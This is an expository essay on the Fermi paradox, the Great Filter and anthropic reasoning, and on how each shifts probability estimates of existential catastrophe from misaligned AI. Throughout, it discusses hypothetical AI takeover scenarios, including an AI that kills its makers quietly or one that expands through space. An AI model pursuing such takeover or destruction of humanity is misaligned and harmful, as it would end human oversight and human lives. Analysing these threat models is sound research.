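The post roughly estimates that humanity's energy use has already grown by seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and would have to grow by another three to 13 before distant astronomers could notice it. Unless humanity is unique, the author expects growth to reach the limit within the next five to seven orders of magnitude. He doesn't know what the limit is and allows that it may well be self-annihilation. He concludes that there is no good reason to worry about the usual AI catastrophe, but plenty of reason to worry about the Great Filter.

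In the model's terms, the argument sets *r* close to zero, because a universe full of civilisations like ours could hardly look empty if many of them expanded. A quiet world is then almost certain. The argument also takes *y*, the chance of an AI catastrophe in such a world, to be low. When a commenter suggested that the filter might act before anything became visible, the author agreed that this was a worry but saw no sign that a superintelligent AI would show the "oddly specific behavior" of destroying humanity and then stopping.

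Another commenter called the first step cherry-picking. The author starts from the idea that other civilisations exist and uses the empty sky to rule out AIs that expand. But the sky is just as empty of civilisations that survived AI and expanded, and the commenter asked why that doesn't count against the idea that other civilisations exist. He also made a similar argument for the opposite conclusion. Among 10²² stars, some civilisations surely wanted to expand, and since none got here, something must have destroyed them. AI is a strong candidate, so the empty sky should make us more afraid of it. He considered this no sounder than the original argument, since it ignores the absence of expanding AIs, and said the original should be given zero weight.

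He is right that the premise needs defending. The author replied that humanity might be the only recognisably technological civilisation, but that this would be strange enough to require an explanation. It might, but needing an explanation isn't evidence that we aren't the only one. If getting this far is very difficult, as a participant in the discussion of *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* observed, humanity could be the first in its region, and machine intelligence might still be its biggest danger.

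The weight is exactly zero only if *r* is exactly one, meaning that an ordinary world is certain to look empty, but it can be very small. With *r* = 0.9, the person in the worked example would lower their estimate of total AI risk from 29.5% to about 29.45%. Someone in the same 2011 discussion gave illustrative probabilities: 70% that intelligence is rare, 20% that it is common and visible, 5% that it is common but invisible, and 5% that it arises often and destroys itself. Ruling out the visible case leaves rare intelligence at 87.5% and the other two at 6.25% each. If the rare civilisations are as likely to expand as the common visible ones, these figures give an *r* of 0.78, and the probability of the quiet world rises only from 10% to 12.5%.

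The commenters mostly passed over a weakness in the second move. The author thinks that an AI would have to stop "magically" to remain invisible, but he also argues that something stops everyone's growth before it becomes visible. If that limit is physical or economic, it would stop AIs too. A machine could displace humanity while using no more energy than humans use today, and then run into the same limit that would have stopped humans, even if it had no peculiar desire to hold back.

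AI risk falls only if the limit takes effect before AI becomes able to take over. The post doesn't show that it does, and by its own figures, energy use could grow at least a thousandfold before anyone far away could notice. A limit somewhere in that range might come too late to protect anyone from AI.

One reply accepted that there might be a filter ahead but drew the opposite practical conclusion. Its writer would rather have humans safe and in control when the filter arrives than let an AI turn the Earth into paperclips first. Even if nothing from Earth can ever spread through space, AI could still deprive people of a long and good future on Earth.

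*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, another LessWrong post, also finds it unlikely that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its makers yet have no interest in expanding. It concludes instead that either the arrival of superhuman AI destroys both the makers and the AI, or humanity is the first intelligent species in the galaxy to get this far. The post favours the second possibility, citing evidence from Earth and planetary science. The first is the third row of the table above, where the silence makes AI look far more dangerous. The AIpocalypse post gives that row little weight, which is largely why it treats the silence as reassuring. Neither post gives much attention to AI that would expand if it could.

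### A filter ahead that isn't AI

*Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group, summarises a more careful case for lowering estimates of AI risk, which Kenzi Amodei made in a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had argued that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad, partly because it brings AI sooner. That judgement depends on his view that the risk humanity runs each year without advanced AI, from pandemics or war for instance, is small compared with the separate risk it runs when AI arrives.

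Amodei used the Great Filter to argue that AI is less worrying than people think and that other risks, especially early ones, are more worrying. One way of reasoning from our own existence suggests that the filter lies ahead of us, because people are more likely to find themselves at our stage if few civilisations die out before reaching it. Like Hanson, Amodei thought the filter was unlikely to be an AI that colonises the universe. If a civilisation is also fairly safe once it has a successful superintelligence, the danger must come before AI. Amodei also concluded that AI is probably harder to build than it seems, and that people should worry more about unknown risks where the known ones look too weak to explain the filter.

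This is close to the second row of the earlier table, where other disasters happen first, so AI risk falls and overall risk rises. But for the choice about hardware, the ratio of the risk of waiting to the risk of AI matters more than either total. If waiting is much more dangerous than Bostrom thought, bringing AI forward looks less bad, even if AI is just as dangerous as before.

One reply raised the possibility of quiet AI failure, for example an AI that releases microscopic machines that eat all life on Earth but don't spread beyond it. In the model, this possibility raises *y*, and if it raises *y* above *x*, Amodei's conclusion about AI reverses.

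Another reply agreed that the known risks aren't nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, but its writer became more confident that the filter is in the past rather than inferring an unknown danger. That amounts to giving the quiet world a low starting probability, which is reasonable. If nobody can name a plausible late filter, that should count against the hypothesis that one exists, even before we consider the absence of visible aliens.

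One participant used the argument to propose that humanity build self-replicating space robots as fast as possible. The participant reasoned that humanity can't slow down the development that leads to quiet extinction, because nobody knows which one it is, but that the robots would break the silence. The hope is to finish them before the unknown danger strikes. This plan has the problem Shulman described in *Future Filter Fatalism*. If a late filter exists, other civilisations presumably thought of this too, and their robots aren't here. The plan would also do nothing about AI risk directly, and machines that copy themselves beyond human reach could add to it.

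Katja Grace, whom Lewis credited with an early treatment of the visibility argument, included a similar view in a draft list of accounts of what important things are happening in the world. In this account, if we take seriously our observations of space and reasoning from our own existence, we are very likely in a Great Filter, which will probably kill us and is unlikely to be AI. She offered it as one account among many, some of which contradict it, including one in which AI agents will control the future.

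As a claim about risk, the sentence implies that overall existential risk is high, but it leaves open whether total AI risk should fall. "Unlikely to be AI" might mean a 20% chance of quiet AI failure in the quiet world, which is low compared with all the alternatives together but could still make AI the most likely single cause. That 20% is lower than the 30% that the person in the worked example feared in an ordinary world, but roughly three times the optimist's starting estimate of about 6%.

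### When evidence for one danger is evidence against the other

In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) calls the risks from a late filter and from AI anti-correlated, because a late filter rules out AIs that usually expand. He models cases in which someone finds evidence for both risks while knowing that at most one is real. He concludes that humanity should possibly be more optimistic about its survival if it has convincing evidence for both risks than if it has such evidence for only one.

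Something like this paradoxical-sounding result appears in the worked example. Suppose the person has taken the silence into account with *r* = 0.01 and now thinks a quiet world is 84% likely. Engineers then discover that machines can travel between the stars far more easily than anyone thought, a finding ten times as likely in an ordinary world as in a quiet one. The probability of a quiet world drops to about 34%. Total AI risk rises from 21.6% to 26.6%, because expanding AIs are plausible again. Overall risk falls from 56.8% to 46.9%, because a filter ahead, the greater danger in this example, is now less plausible.

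The same conclusion also follows from considering how reliable warnings are. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be a perfect judge of danger or an alarmist who always warns of everything. Before hearing him, you assign a 20% probability to a late filter, 20% to misaligned AI and 60% to neither. If he warns only of AI, he must be the perfect judge, so catastrophe is certain. If he warns of both, he must be the alarmist, since at most one danger is real. His warnings are then uninformative, and the total risk is still 40%.

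## How far silence can move the estimate if life may be rare

How much the silence should change the risk estimate depends on *r*, the probability of seeing no aliens in an ordinary world. The rarer civilisations are, the higher *r* is. Nobody can measure *r* directly, but several researchers have estimated the probability that humanity has no neighbours.

### Why best guesses mislead

The usual tool for estimating the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy at any one time is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake formulated in 1961. It multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form in the galaxy, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system, the shares of those that go on to develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. People often use a single best guess for each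 factor and get a large number, which makes it puzzling that the galaxy looks empty.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to show how multiplying best guesses can mislead. Suppose that nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then contain 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it contains none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

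Both calculations give an average of 100 civilisations. In the second, about half of all draws produce fewer than nine, but a few produce as many as 51,200 and keep the average high. Someone who works out only the average will therefore be far too surprised by an empty galaxy.

### The full model

Sandberg and his co-authors gave each factor in the Drake equation a range that reflected what scientists know about it. They let the lifetime of a detectable civilisation vary from 100 years to 10 billion years, the share of life-bearing planets that develop intelligence from one in 1,000 to one, and the share of intelligent species that become detectable from one in 100 to one.

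They gave the origin of life a far wider range, assuming that life would typically begin about once on a habitable planet, but with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The range is this wide because nobody knows how life began. It may have needed a thin film of concentrated chemicals in a warm place, or it may have been able to start anywhere in an ocean, so the available volume is uncertain by 20 orders of magnitude or more. If a long molecule had to come together by chance, the rate falls exponentially with the molecule's length, so a modest uncertainty about length becomes an enormous uncertainty about the rate.

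With these ranges, the mean number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. The chance that humanity is alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. These figures are the chances that the expected number of civilisations is below one, which the paper treats as nearly the same thing. The result depends mostly on the origin of life. Even with every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that humanity is alone is still 41% for the galaxy and 32% for the observable universe.

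These figures do not account for the absence of visible aliens. The next table shows how they change after different observations and gives the median values of two of the factors.

| What astronomers have not found | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Share of habitable planets with life (median) | Lifetime of a detectable civilisation (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million years |
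| A civilisation at any of 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
| A civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 450,000 years |
| A civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 years |
| Settlers in our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1 million years |

The last two columns matter most for AI. The silence lowers the median for the origin of life by a factor of between seven and 10³⁷, but lowers the median lifetime of civilisations by a factor of at most about two. The factor that explains the silence is nearly always the origin of life.

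In the model in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, only the probability of life originating can be low enough to leave a universe of 10²² stars empty. A civilisation's lifetime can't be shorter than 100 years, so lowering it from its median reduces the number of civilisations by at most a factor of 10,000, which is far too little. The paper therefore concludes that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon go extinct.

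### When the conclusion fails

Sandberg and his co-authors say their conclusion could change if scientists reduced the uncertainty about the past factors to less than seven orders of magnitude. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) assumes the extreme case, in which every habitable, Earth-like planet eventually produces a technological civilisation. The past factors then can't explain the silence, and the typical civilisation can last at most about 5,000 years if the expected number in the galaxy is to be no more than one. If fewer planets produce civilisations, each can last longer.

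The conclusion could also change if the share of civilisations that become detectable is radically uncertain, as anyone who takes a late filter seriously thinks it is. In the model, at least one intelligent species in 100 becomes detectable, whereas a late filter might let through only one in 10²⁰. So the small effect on humanity's prospects results partly from the ranges used in the calculation.

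Someone who gives the quiet world a 5% chance can still use the rest of the model, taking the chance of being alone as a rough value for *r*. If *r* is 0.52, the silence multiplies the odds of a quiet world by 1.9, and if *r* is 0.38, it multiplies them by 2.6. The last row of the table implies a similar factor of 2.2, because the absence of settlers can raise 38% to 85% only if its prior probability in the model was 45%. By the same method, none of the other observations in the table multiplies the odds by more than about 1.4.

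So the probability of a quiet world rises from 5% to between 9% and 12%. In the worked example, total AI risk starts at 29.5% and falls by less than one percentage point. Even the pessimist's estimate falls only from 86.5% to about 81.5%.

The match is rough, partly because the Drake equation counts civilisations that are detectable at one time, whereas *r* depends on whether any civilisation has *ever* begun to expand. If a civilisation lasts a million years, far more will have existed over the galaxy's history than exist now. This difference in time scale matters less than it seems, because a few orders of magnitude make little difference to a distribution that spans hundreds of them. The chance of being alone also includes cases in which civilisations arose but died young or stayed undetectable, and some of those cases belong in the quiet world.

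The figure for the universe, 38%, is a better guide than the figure for the galaxy, because civilisations must be much rarer than one per galaxy for a universe of expanders to look empty. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculated how common self-spreading machines would have to be to fill half the universe by now. One launch for roughly every million galaxies, or 10¹⁷ stars, would be enough at a tenth of the speed of light, and one per billion galaxies would be enough close to the speed of light.

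Radio silence alone would justify a smaller change. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) modelled planets that gain and lose life, intelligence and technology at random. They estimated the chance that a signal would have reached Earth in the roughly 65 years that people have been able to detect one. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance was below 42%. If other planets typically take as long as Earth did to produce technology, it was below 6%.

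The starting distribution matters more than any of these details. Sandberg and his co-authors also drew each factor at random from other researchers' published guesses, which gave only a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, with an uncertainty range from 0.2% to 20%. An *r* of 10% would multiply the odds of a quiet world by ten.

### How the prior decides the answer

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, had already shown how much depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities someone assigns before looking at the evidence. They considered *N* planets that could support life and split the path to visible expansion into three parts. Let *b* be the chance that such a planet develops simple life, *s* the chance that simple life goes on to reach humanity's stage, and *f*, as before, the chance that a human-stage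 civilisation expands visibly. (They used different letters.) The probability that none of the planets produces a visible expansion is

(1 − *b* × *s* × *f*)ᴺ

The chance of silence is practically zero when *b* × *s* × *f* is much larger than 1/*N*, so given the silence, at least one of the three chances must be small. It could be *f*, so the expected value of *f* falls.

Verendel and Häggström tried three priors. In the first two, the three chances are independent of one another. The first prior makes every value between zero and one equally likely for each chance, and the second makes every order of magnitude between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and one equally likely. The third spreads probability over the same orders of magnitude but makes all three chances equal, so that complexity is either likely to arise at every level or unlikely at all of them. With 10²² planets, their model gives the following expected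 values of *f*.

| Prior | Before any evidence | After the silence | If we also find simple alien life | If we also find a human-level civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all values equally likely | 50% | 3.8% | 2.0% | about 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Independent, all orders of magnitude equally likely | 0.43% | 0.42% | 0.35% | about 10⁻²¹ |
| All three chances equal | 0.43% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

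The silence lowers *f* in every row, but by very different amounts. The top row overstates the effect because its prior gives almost no weight to the possibility that life is extremely rare. As Verendel and Häggström point out, the chance that life begins could easily be below 10⁻⁵⁰ if it needs one particular long molecule, yet this prior gives that a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰. The prior in the middle row gives real weight to the possibility that life is extremely rare, and the silence then hardly changes *f*.

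The same priors give very different values of *r*. If nearly every human-stage civilisation expands, the prior in the top row gives an empty sky a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²¹, so the silence would be overwhelming evidence for a quiet world. The prior in the middle row gives an empty sky a probability of about 98%, so the silence multiplies the odds of a quiet world by only 1.02. If the three chances are equal, a universe where civilisations usually expand must also be one where they usually arise, so an empty sky is again practically impossible.

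It therefore matters whether the chance that life arises is independent of the chance that civilisations expand. The rarity of life can explain the silence without any bad news about the future only if life can be rare in a universe where civilisations often expand. Verendel and Häggström consider perfect correlation too extreme, but a weaker link is easy to imagine, since the same laws of physics govern every stage. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* reports only modest effects from two more specific links, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts that affect many planets at once.

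Verendel and Häggström call their conclusions highly tentative. Most sciences have either independent support for the prior or enough data that the prior matters little, but this question has neither.

### What finding alien life would do

Both independent priors support the earlier argument that finding alien life would be bad news for anyone who hopes humanity will spread through space. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) notes that, on this argument, the news is worse the closer the aliens are to humanity's stage of development. In the table, finding simple life lowers *f* only moderately, because *s* can still explain the silence, but finding another human-level civilisation would leave *f* as the only explanation.

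If the three chances are equal, the lesson reverses, because finding life raises *b* and therefore the other two as well. Finding simple alien life would make *f* about 100 times as large as it was after the silence. That would be an improvement, but *f* would still be only about one in 50 million. The chances don't have to be perfectly correlated for this result. Verendel and Häggström prove that it still holds if a small enough share of the prior in the top row is mixed in.

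A discovery would also rule out most of the scenarios in which life is rare in the model of Sandberg and his co-authors. If life began on nearly every habitable planet, their ranges would allow no fewer than one civilisation per 100,000 galaxies, or about 100,000 in the observable universe. Rare life could then no longer explain an empty universe, and *r* would be close to zero.

Microbes alone might not be enough for this. They would need to have originated separately from life on Earth, since meteorites can carry material between planets, and be capable of evolving much further. Sandberg and his co-authors include in their "origin of life" the step from early RNA-based biology to one in which genes encode proteins, and think this step may be very hard. Finding a planet full of organisms that never took it would leave much of the uncertainty in place.

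If finding alien microbes lowered *r* from 0.4 to 0.01, the person in the worked example should become less worried about AI but more worried in general. Someone who thinks the three chances rise and fall together should instead conclude that every kind of expansion, including misaligned expansion, has become more likely.

The ruins of a dead civilisation would be more informative, because they might show how it ended and whether AI was responsible. In the model, though, they would lower *f* about as much as a living civilisation would, because after the silence *f* is already so small that we expect failure.

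### Whether intelligence is hard to evolve

Much of the case for rare civilisations rests on an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter made in 1983. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. Carter saw no reason why evolving intelligence should take about as long as a star lasts. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than a star ages, humans should have appeared when the Sun was young. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, it rarely evolves in time, and when it does, it tends to appear late. Carter preferred the second explanation and concluded that evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available.

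Later writers proposed more steps. The most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spread fairly evenly over the Earth's history, as the argument predicts.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation of why humans appeared late. For most of the Earth's history, its surface may have been unable to support humans or some of their key ancestors. Similar planets might take about as long to become suitable.

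They also question whether an event that seems to have happened once must have been improbable, since other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants and algae, for instance, acquired their light-harvesting structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had died out in the distant past, nobody today would know that the step had happened twice.

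The first organisms to take an evolutionary step may also prevent others from repeating it. They can occupy the available niche or change the environment so much that the step becomes impossible. For example, early photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, destroying the conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues question the hard-steps model but don't claim to have refuted it. If they are right, civilisations should be more common and *r* smaller, but it is hard to say by how much. The 38% figure comes mainly from ignorance about the chemistry of life's origin, and their argument that the steps needn't have been improbable doesn't show that they were likely. The critique is a bigger problem for Hanson's later model, in which civilisations expand as spheres, because that model assumes hard steps. Kipping built his simpler model partly to avoid that assumption.

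In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language really were hard steps. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and in living cells the genes encode the machinery that reads them, so both had to develop together. They think evolution can get through such a bottleneck only along a narrow path. They present this as a conjecture with supporting models, and it doesn't provide a probability to use for *r*.

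### Recent evidence that life starts easily

Since 2025, several researchers have argued that life begins quickly on planets like the Earth. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, used a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, only about 200 million years after the oceans formed. Evolution may need around four billion years to produce intelligent observers, so they might find that life began early on their planet even if it usually starts slowly. Kipping allowed for this and still found odds of at least 13 to one in favour of a rapid origin. He warns that the date may prove wrong and that Earth-like conditions may themselves be rare.

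In the model by Sandberg and his co-authors, fast and slow origins of life start out about equally likely. Evidence favouring a fast origin by 13 to one would cut the chance that we are alone from 38% to roughly 5%. The silence would then multiply the odds of a quiet world by about 18, and total AI risk in the worked example would fall from 29.5% to about 25%.

This is probably close to the largest effect that life's early start on Earth can have. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) conclude in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the early start doesn't rule out life being extremely rare. Below a certain rate, making life rarer hardly changes when it should appear on the few planets that have it, so the date can't distinguish rare life from almost impossible life. Someone who starts nearly certain that life is rare should therefore remain fairly confident of it after learning the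 date.

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, get a much smaller *r*. They reran the calculation from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* and found a 48% chance of being alone in the galaxy and a 26% chance of being alone in the observable universe. The 26% is lower than the original 38%, apparently because they used a spread of about 22 orders of magnitude for the origin of life instead of 50. They then excluded theories on which a universe like ours would have less than a 5% chance of containing any civilisation. This reduced the chance of being alone to 32% for the galaxy and 2.4% for the observable universe.

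With an *r* of 2.4%, the silence would multiply the odds of a quiet world by about 42. In the worked example, total AI risk would fall to about 23% and overall risk rise to about 54%. But an *r* this low requires treating humanity's existence as evidence about how common civilisations are, as Daniel Whitmire also does in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) when he argues that life starts quickly. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), Kipping and Lewis reject any lower limit of this kind, because the universe seems to extend far beyond the part we can observe and most regions of that size could be lifeless. Without the limit, Baak and Snoek's estimate of the chance that we are alone in the observable universe remains 26%, and the silence multiplies the odds of a quiet world by about four.

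## What changes if our own existence counts as evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's existence is evidence that civilisations are common. One popular rule for this kind of reasoning implies that the filter almost certainly lies ahead of humanity. Anyone who accepts that rule should change their risk estimates far more than the astronomical searches alone would justify.

### Two rules for reasoning from existence

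In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu uses an example from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and can't see anyone else.

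Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who might have existed. This favours hypotheses on which more people are in your situation. Tails produces 100 times as many people as heads, so before you know your room number, you consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. If you then learn you are in room 7, the odds become even, because exactly one person wakes up in room 7 either way.

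Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who actually exist, or from some group of them called a reference class. Waking up is no evidence about the coin, since somebody would have woken up either way. Finding yourself in room 7 is strong evidence for heads, because the chance of that was one in ten if the coin landed heads and one in 1,000 if it landed tails. Heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.

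Each rule has a consequence that many people find absurd. SSA leads to the "doomsday argument". About 100 billion people have lived so far, and under SSA we are much more likely to be among the first 100 billion if there will only ever be 200 billion people than if there will be 200 trillion. On this reasoning, humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think. SIA cancels this argument, because a future with 1,000 times as many people also gives us 1,000 times as many chances to exist.

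The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the theories of everything to two, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely.

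### Why SIA puts the filter ahead

Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks the doomsday argument. In March 2010, Katja Grace showed in *SIA doomsday* that it creates a new one. She imagined three worlds, with the filter before life in the first, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonisation in the third. In her diagram, which Hanson described in the blog post *Very Bad News*, each world has three planets. Only one planet reaches humanity's stage in each of the two early-filter worlds, but all three do in the late-filter world. Three of the five planets at humanity's stage are therefore in the late-filter world, so SIA raises the probability of a late filter from one third to three fifths.

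With realistic numbers of stars, the shift is very large. In a thesis passage quoted by Xu, Grace considers someone who sees only a one in a billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects a factor of ten ahead at most. SIA would still make this person fairly confident that half of the filter lies ahead. Suppose the whole filter is 22 factors of ten. If 11 of them lie ahead instead of one, civilisations at humanity's stage are ten billion times as common, which more than outweighs odds of a billion to one against.

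SIA also all but eliminates the reassuring explanation that civilisations are rare. In the 2011 example, that explanation had a probability of 87.5% after accounting for the silence. Under SIA, the two remaining explanations, that civilisations stay invisible or that they destroy themselves, have a probability of 50% each.

Hanson wrote in *Very Bad News* that he would now "drastically increase" his estimate of existential risk and was far more eager to improve refuges where some people might survive a disaster. That November, in *Beware Future Filters*, he noted that extrapolating from past wars and pandemics suggests a low risk of anything that kills everyone. He still thought that nearly all of the filter was probably in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, but he wasn't willing to bet humanity's future on it.

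*SIA won't doom you*, a LessWrong post by someone who had at first accepted the argument, soon objected that it leaves out time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and any argument about the filter depends on how long civilisations have had to expand. If they had all appeared in the last few thousand years, the sky would be empty even if most of them were about to spread, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, since planets have been forming for billions of years. If there are many civilisations now, there were probably many a few million years ago too.

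A different objection, in *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, was that people on Earth know far more than their stage of development. They also know their planet's history and chemistry, and nobody on another planet within any reasonable distance could share those experiences, so the number of aliens seems irrelevant. The author later withdrew the objection after considering four planets, one of which has life if the filter is early and all of which do if it is late. Earth then has a one in four chance of having people on it if the filter is early, and is certain to have them if it is late. Existing on Earth in particular therefore favours the late filter by four to one.

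Grace explained in *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* why SIA cancels the old doomsday argument but not hers. The old argument compares hypotheses that differ only in how many people come later, while hers compares hypotheses that differ in how many people are in our position. When more people are in our position, their total is larger, which matters under SIA, and their share of all people can be larger too, which matters under SSA. According to the abstract of her thesis in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), all three rules she compared imply a greater risk of extinction than people would otherwise think, although SSA gives different results for some parameters.

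### Olson and Ord's calculation

Olson and Ord (2022), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, model the argument in an expanding universe, which also addresses the objection about time. Human-stage civilisations appear at random places at a rate *γ* per unit of volume and time. The rate follows the formation of Earth-like planets, with a delay of several billion years for evolution. A fraction *f* of these civilisations expand. (Olson and Ord call it *q*, but this report uses *q* for the probability of a quiet world.) Each expander spreads in all directions at a fraction *β* of the speed of light and occupies every galaxy it reaches.

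By now, the average number of expanders that should have reached any given place is

*n* = *γ* × *f* × *β*³ × *S*

where *S* is a constant that reflects how much space and time expanders have had. It is about 1,268 if we measure distance in billions of light-years and time in billions of years. The chance that none has arrived, which is also the share of space that is still empty, is

*g* = e⁻ⁿ

People are in humanity's position if they belong to a human-stage civilisation that has appeared about now in empty space. The number of such people is proportional to *γ* × *g*, so SIA multiplies the prior probability of each combination of *γ*, *f* and *β* by *γ* × *g*.

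The next step is to average over *γ*, which nobody knows to within dozens of orders of magnitude. Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, over a range that might run from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰. This makes the prior density of *γ* proportional to 1/*γ*, which cancels the *γ* in *γ* × *g*. What remains is e⁻ⁿ, and adding it up over all values of *γ* gives 1/(*f* × *β*³ × *S*). If P(*f*) is someone's prior for the chance of expansion, SIA therefore makes their new probability proportional to

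P(*f*) / *f*

If civilisations are a tenth as likely to expand, ten times as many can appear before expanders fill the available space. The self-indication assumption (SIA) therefore favours the less expansive hypothesis by a factor of ten.

Suppose someone thinks *f* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.09. SIA shifts the odds to ten to one in favor of 0.09, and the average chance of expansion falls from 49.5% to 16.4%. If they instead think every value between 0.0001 and 1 is equally likely, the average falls from 50% to about 11%.

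The formula stops working when *f* is extremely small, because *γ* can't rise indefinitely. To use it for values of *f* down to one in 10,000 and speeds down to a tenth of light speed, the prior for *γ* must extend well beyond 10,000 civilisations per cubic billion light-years per billion years. That is very roughly one new civilisation per hundred galaxies every billion years, which isn't an extravagant assumption. Once *f* is so small that expanders hardly occupy any space even at the highest possible *γ*, lowering *f* further makes no room for more people. SIA then gives no basis for choosing between, say, 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻⁵⁰.

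Even with this limit, SIA overwhelmingly favours the quiet-world hypothesis. In the worked example, if aligned expansion accounts for 55 of the 60 percentage points of good outcomes, civilisations in the ordinary world have an 80% chance of expanding. If expanders travel at half the speed of light and *γ* can be as high as 10,000, the quiet world has on average more than a million times as many people in humanity's position as the ordinary world. The quiet world's probability rises from 5% to over 99.99%. Total AI risk falls from 29.5% to 20%, but overall existential risk rises from 41% to 60%.

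### Why an empty survey leaves the chance of expansion unchanged

In the model, most of this pessimism comes from the fact that humanity appeared in a part of space that nobody had already occupied, not from telescope observations.

Suppose astronomers complete a survey that would reveal every expander whose light has reached the Earth, and find none. The expected number of expanders visible but not yet here is *γ* × *f* × (1 − *β*³) × *S*. The chance that none are visible and none have arrived is therefore e to the power of −*γ* × *f* × *S*. Summing this over all values of *γ* gives 1/(*f* × *S*), so the probability of each *f* is still proportional to P(*f*)/*f*.

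The survey shows that expanders are rarer than we might have thought, but this could be because fewer civilisations arise. If expanders travel at half the speed of light, the survey lowers the plausible upper limit on *γ* by a factor of eight, whatever the value of *f*. It reduces the expected number of human-stage civilisations by the same proportion whether *f* is 0.9 or 0.09, so the odds between those values remain one to ten. For the same reason, even detecting one or more expanders would not change the model's estimate of *f*.

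By contrast, the survey does change beliefs about speed. Before the survey, SIA divides the probability of each speed by *β*³, because slow expanders leave more empty space in which people can appear. Olson and Ord imagine someone who thinks the fastest practical speed is equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light. SIA makes this person 99.9% confident of the lower speed. Slow expanders would be easy to see long before they arrived, so finding none makes the lower speed less likely. An empty survey of 30% of the sky reduces that confidence to 73%, and an empty survey of the whole sky restores the original even odds.

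Someone who accepts SIA should therefore have been pessimistic about *f* before anyone looked for Dyson spheres in other galaxies. This conclusion depends on the very wide prior for *γ*. If biologists could show how often civilisations arise, the estimate of *γ* could no longer shift, and a survey that found no Dyson spheres would be evidence against high values of *f* in the usual way.

### Which existential risks become more likely

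Olson and Ord also say that SIA amplifies all independent, universal sources of existential risk. They reason that the chance of expansion may be a product of several independent chances, such as the chance of surviving until the necessary technology exists and the chance of then choosing to expand. SIA divides the prior for each chance by the value of that chance, as it does for *f*, so we should become more pessimistic about both survival and the wish to expand.

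The condition that a risk be universal matters. A danger that only humans face doesn't affect how many other civilisations expand, so SIA gives no reason to think it greater. But the claim is still too broad, because it assumes that a civilisation must survive in order for anything to expand from its planet. A misaligned AI that expands fills space just as its makers would have done. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which extends this kind of calculation, Tristan Cook explicitly counts such an AI as an expander. ("Grabby" civilisations are those that expand fast and visibly change the space they control.)

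Misaligned expansion is therefore part of *f*, and SIA makes it less likely. In *Beware Future Filters*, Hanson extended his remark about unfriendly AI to descendants whose values drift away from ours and to self-copying nanomachines that spread rapidly through space. Neither can be a late filter, because both would still be visible across the sky.

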